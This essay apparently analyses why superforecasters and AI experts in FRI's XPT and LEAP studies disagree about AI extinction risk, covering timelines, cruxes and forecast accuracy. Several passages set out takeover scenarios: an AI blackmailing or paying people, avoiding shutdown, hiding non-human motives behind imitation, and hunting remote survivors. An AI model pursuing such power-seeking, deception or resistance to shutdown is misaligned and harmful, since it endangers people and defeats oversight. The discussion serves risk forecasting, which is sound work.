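Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at most kinds of thinking by 2100. But the sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force in the world was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. The sceptics apparently expected people to stay in charge for centuries after building such systems.

The sceptics argued that the last few per cent of tasks might take a long time to automate, as they have with self-driving cars. They also argued that physical work is often harder for machines than abstract reasoning, and that an AI without capable robots would struggle to control land, factories and energy. Companies and governments also take years to adopt a new technology, and might decide that AI is too expensive or too dangerous. Some sceptics thought useful data would run short. Two said they would change their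 view of AI progress if systems could learn from sight and touch as humans do.

Concerned participants replied that existing methods might be enough if combined cleverly. They argued that once AI could do the work of AI researchers faster and more cheaply than people, progress would speed up further, and AI would quickly go from human level to far beyond it. They added that an AI would not need robots if it could work through computers, or pay or blackmail people to act for it.

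Superforecasters and AI experts in the XPT may disagree about AI extinction partly because they disagree about when advanced AI will arrive. According to the *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the superforecasters' forecast more than quadrupled when they assumed advanced AI by 2070. That would raise their closing-survey forecast from 0.225% to about 1%. The AI experts' median in that survey was 2% without this assumption. Different expectations about timing could therefore explain up to two-thirds of the gap on a logarithmic scale. The true share is probably smaller, because the experts would presumably also have given a higher figure under the same assumption.

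The 2023 study included a similar test, which asked forecasters to assume that by 2070 there is a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. The sceptics gave this a 2% chance and the concerned group 43%. Assuming it happened, the sceptics' median forecast for an existential catastrophe was 0.5%, five times their starting figure, and the concerned group's was 26%. So even if the two groups, which FRI had picked for their disagreement, agreed that explosive growth would happen, their medians would still differ by more than 25 percentage points.

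Of the 22 participants, ten thought such growth would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower the risk, and four saw no effect. Some took it as a sign of very powerful AI, while others reasoned that people who had got that much useful work out of AI must have learned to control it.

### Whether AI systems would develop harmful goals

The sceptics pointed out that an AI could have any of countless goals, and that few of them involve killing people. One put the chance that a sentient AI would seek human extinction at 15%, and thought a few other sceptics would find this high. Another observed that people kill the cockroaches in their kitchens but have never tried to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. Sceptics also argued that violence is risky for whoever starts it, and that deceiving people takes effort, so a deceptive system would perform worse than an honest one. They added that developers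 train AI on human writing, and that it might absorb human values from that writing.

Concerned participants relied mainly on instrumental convergence, the idea that a few intermediate aims, such as gaining resources and avoiding being switched off, help with almost any final goal. An AI told to add money to a bank account might therefore push people aside without intending any harm. They thought it was hard to set limits on a goal that would prevent this. They also thought that even if careful developers managed it, somebody would eventually build a system without limits, and systems made safe by restricting what they can do would be poorly placed to stop it.

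They also doubted that training an AI on human data would give it human values. A person can learn to predict what an animal will do without thinking as the animal does. An AI might likewise learn to imitate people while having quite different motives, and nobody would notice until it met a situation unlike those in its training.

The two sides disagree partly because they count goals differently. Few goals include the death of humanity, as the sceptics say, but many could lead to it if an AI pursued them on a scale that used up the land and energy people need. The dispute therefore depends largely on how ambitious AI systems will be, and in 2023 neither side had much evidence about that. The sceptics said that instrumental convergence had only been shown to be possible, and that they wouldn't give it much weight until someone demonstrated it in real systems.

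### How hard it is to kill everyone

One sceptic thought that an all-out nuclear war with present stockpiles would very probably kill 60% of people but was unlikely to kill 99.99%. Others listed places where people would survive. Iqaluit, in the Canadian Arctic, has about 10,000 people and can be reached only by air or sea. Three-quarters of Papua New Guinea's population live by subsistence farming in the countryside, so more than seven million people there might barely depend on the rest of the world.

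Seven million survivors would be well above the floor of one million people in FRI's 2023 definition, but the definition also requires world output to climb back above $1 trillion a year at some point in the next million years. Seven million people would each have to produce about $143,000 a year to reach that level. Their descendants would have to multiply and rebuild, which seems likely after a plague or a war but much less likely if a hostile AI is still around.

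Concerned participants mostly accepted that killing everyone with today's technology would be extremely difficult, but they expected an AI to have better technology and plenty of time. One imagined an AI that first makes itself popular by making the world rich. In this scenario, after some years of very fast growth, hardly anyone lives in remote places, and the AI knows where those few people are. Others argued that humans' failure to think of a workable method is little evidence of what a much cleverer system could devise.

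This dispute can explain only part of the gap. The groups' forecasts also differed widely on whether 60% of humanity would die, and survivors in remote places wouldn't affect the answer to that question.

### How well society would respond

Sceptics expected people to notice trouble and react. One compared humanity to an immune system, in which each harmful act by an AI would provoke a stronger defence. The same sceptic described a "warning paradox", in which their own forecast was low partly because other people had made high forecasts and were working on the problem as a result. Others noted that regulators had slowed self-driving cars, and that governments had started to pay attention after ChatGPT came out.

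Concerned participants pointed to nuclear weapons, which have spread despite treaties and have come close to being used several times, and to the slow response to climate change. Regulation usually follows an accident, but the first serious accident with a very capable AI might leave no chance to regulate afterward. Companies would also have reasons to take the risk, because a firm that sees a small chance of causing a catastrophe and a much larger chance of becoming enormously rich would keep the wealth while everybody shared the danger.

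In ten-minute forecasts, the sceptics gave a 10% chance that the US government would, by 2030, require AI systems to be tested before release. The concerned group gave 80%. One might expect the sceptics to have forecast more regulation. Perhaps they thought that governments would act when a danger became visible and that little would be visible by 2030. The forecasts may also be unreliable. In a ten-minute forecast on whether at least four of 12 proposed US policies would be in place by 2030, the sceptics said 15% and the concerned group 65%. When participants spent about an hour on whether at least five would be, the sceptics said 50% and the concerned group 36%.

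### Long arguments and base rates

Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claims were extraordinary. The sceptics thought it extraordinary to claim that a species that has lasted hundreds of thousands of years will die out within decades. They recalled earlier technological scares, such as the fear that computers would fail in the year 2000. The concerned group found it extraordinary to claim that humans would carry on safely beside something much cleverer than themselves. They pointed to the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived.

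One concerned participant described the difference as two ways of setting up the sum. Sceptics tend to list what must go wrong and multiply:

P(extinction) = P(A) × P(B) × P(C) × …

Concerned people tend to list what must go right and multiply:

P(survival) = P(X) × P(Y) × P(Z) × …

Suppose each list has five items, and a forecaster who knows nothing about them gives each item a 50% chance. The sceptics' calculation then produces a 3% chance of extinction, and the concerned group's produces 97%. Nearly all of the difference comes from which outcome the forecaster treats as the default.

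A recorded call shows how hard this is to settle. A sceptic who put the risk at about one in a thousand said that current safeguards didn't look sufficient and that better ones might not arrive in time. The concerned participant couldn't see how those views fitted with such a low estimate. The moderator suggested that the sceptic was leaving room for a huge number of possibilities nobody had thought of. The concerned participant asked, "Why does the complexity save you?", since unforeseen developments could be bad as well as good.

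That objection is strong. A forecaster who expects surprises still needs a reason to think that 999 in every 1,000 of them will leave humanity alive. The sceptics' reason is the historical record, in which confident theories about complicated events have usually failed and people have coped. The record is evidence, but it contains no case of a competitor more intelligent than humans, so it can't justify as much confidence about AI as it does about asteroids.

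### What a crux is worth

Since the arguments changed few minds, FRI looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's forecasts. The researchers and participants suggested about 250. They gathered ten-minute forecasts on 33 of these and hour-long forecasts on four questions, one of which covered the period to 2070.

A crux is worth more if its answer would move a forecast a long way and if either answer is reasonably likely. FRI's "value of information" combines the two:

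VOI = P(C) × D(yes) + P(not C) × D(no)

Here P(C) is the chance that the answer is yes, and D measures how far the forecast would move after each answer. If a forecast moves from q to p, then D = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)). FRI divides the result by the value of the best possible question, which is whether the catastrophe will happen.

One question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. FRI used two participants, whom it calls Blake and Yael, as its example.

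| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| The same, if evaluators find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| The same, if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

For Yael, the formula gives 1.35% of the maximum, so even this question is worth very little compared with knowing the outcome. To estimate how much the answer would narrow the gap between the two, FRI averages their chances of a yes (using odds), which gives 22.2%. Weighting the gaps after a yes and after a no by that chance gives about 21.7 points. FRI reports 21.5 because it measures disagreement on a logarithmic scale, finds a fall of 5.35%, and reduces the 22.7-point gap by that percentage.

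This question was the best crux in the study. Counting its ten-minute version, it was the most useful question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. But answering it would remove only about a twentieth of the disagreement between Blake and Yael on average. The gap would shrink only if evaluators found nothing, because finding the abilities would make both of them worry more, Yael much more than Blake.

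Mathematics helps explain why such questions do so little. A forecaster who expects to change their mind in a particular direction should do so now. Yael should therefore expect the gap to average 22.7 points after the question is answered, the same as today. Blake, who thinks a yes is less likely, should expect 20.9. A question can narrow the expected gap in points only if the two sides disagree about its answer, and FRI found that experts and superforecasters often agreed about AI's near future.

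The table gives each group's median chance of several events by 2030, along with its median forecast of existential catastrophe if each event happens. The groups' initial forecasts of existential catastrophe were 0.1% and 25%.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find the three abilities | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
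| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
| The XPT superforecasters' median for AI extinction reaches 5% | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% |
| Experts accept a theoretical way to make AI safe | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous maths problems | 20% | 0.12% | 10% | 20% |

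Each group would learn most by 2030 from people like themselves changing their minds. If the safety researchers became less worried, the concerned group's median forecast would fall from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's forecast wouldn't change. The most likely reason is that participants expected people they trusted to change their minds only for good reasons.

McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 24 people, mostly AI and existential-risk experts, turned their ideas into 75 questions, and found a similar pattern. Superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harm, such as AI causing mass deaths without an effective response. Experts also valued questions about whether developers had made AI safe. This fits the sceptics' demand for demonstrations, but the support is weak because only eight superforecasters rated the questions.

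Most of the narrowing depends on the question about evaluators resolving "no", which can't happen before the end of 2030. A "yes" requires evaluators to establish all three abilities in real or realistic conditions. METR also estimates how long a software task AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. By the spring of 2026, AI could do three-hour tasks with 80% reliability, which most forecasters had expected only at the end of the year. This makes a "yes" somewhat more likely, because an AI would need to work for long stretches without help to do what the question describes, but METR's measure doesn't directly test any of the three abilities.

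The maths question may be settled much sooner. In September 2026, AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems on FRI's list, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, although formal validation could take several years. The sceptics had thought this was twice as likely as the concerned group did. By their own forecasts, it should hardly matter to either group. The sceptics' median would be 0.12% and the concerned group's 20%, slightly below the 23.75% it gave if AI failed to solve one.

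### What forecasters got wrong about AI

Resolved questions can test the two sides' expectations about the speed of AI progress. On the 38 XPT questions that the Forecasting Research Institute scored in 2025, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but not on the AI questions. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to four results that AI later achieved.

| What AI achieved by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
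|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

By Bayes' rule, each of the four results favours the experts' view of AI progress by a factor of two to four. Multiplying the factors gives about 65, which overstates the evidence because the results all reflect the same fast progress and so aren't independent. The combined factor is probably closer to the 2.5 that the averages imply.

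The superforecasters' tendency to expect slow change worked better on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, the experts by nearly twice as much. Individual forecasters in either group failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Neither rule helps with forecasting extinction, because there is no past trend to extend.

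Superforecasters have since moved towards faster timelines. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares LEAP panellists' ratings of AI's likely importance by 2040, given in summer 2025 and spring 2026, on a scale where the credit card rates 7, electricity 8 and the rise of humans 10. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which roughly halved the difference.

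The superforecasters now expect some AI milestones slightly earlier than the experts do. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the superforecasters' median year is 2047 and the experts' is 2050. The superforecasters also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, and the experts expected this by 2030.

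Forecasts of AI progress may still be too slow. Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with events and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on output and employment. This fits the sceptics' view that the economy absorbs new technology slowly, though a few years is a short test.

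### What this implies for the extinction forecasts

These errors are good evidence that the superforecasters of 2022 expected powerful AI too late, and that part of their extinction forecast was too low as a result. The XPT's closing survey allows a rough estimate of the effect. Superforecasters gave a 13% chance that AI could fully substitute for human labour by 2070, and about a 1% chance of extinction if it could. Their overall forecast of 0.225% implies a chance of about 0.11% if it couldn't. If they now gave such AI a 60% chance by 2070, roughly what LEAP's superforecasters imply, their overall extinction forecast would be 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 0.11%, or about 0.64%.

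That is almost three times the earlier figure, but less than a third of the 2% that the AI experts gave in the same survey. Even if the superforecasters were certain about the date, their forecast would rise only to 1%. The real increase may be smaller, because LEAP's definition of artificial general intelligence is easier to meet than the XPT's and its superforecasters may not be the same people.

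A stronger conclusion would require showing that the superforecasters' 1% is too low, and none of the 38 questions tested that. They covered topics such as test scores, energy and weapons, but not whether AI systems seek power, whether anyone could kill the last survivors, or whether governments respond in time.

The habit of expecting slow change may have produced both the errors about AI and the low extinction forecasts, in which case the errors are a reason to trust those forecasts less. I expect this is partly true. If so, the XPT participants with the best short-run scores should have been more worried about AI, but the Forecasting Research Institute found no such link. That test is weak, because the scores combine questions about AI with questions about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons.

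The newer LEAP answers suggest that groups can roughly agree on when artificial general intelligence will arrive and still disagree about AI's consequences. In the spring 2026 survey, superforecasters expected artificial general intelligence slightly sooner than experts did, and 69.8% of them expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts.
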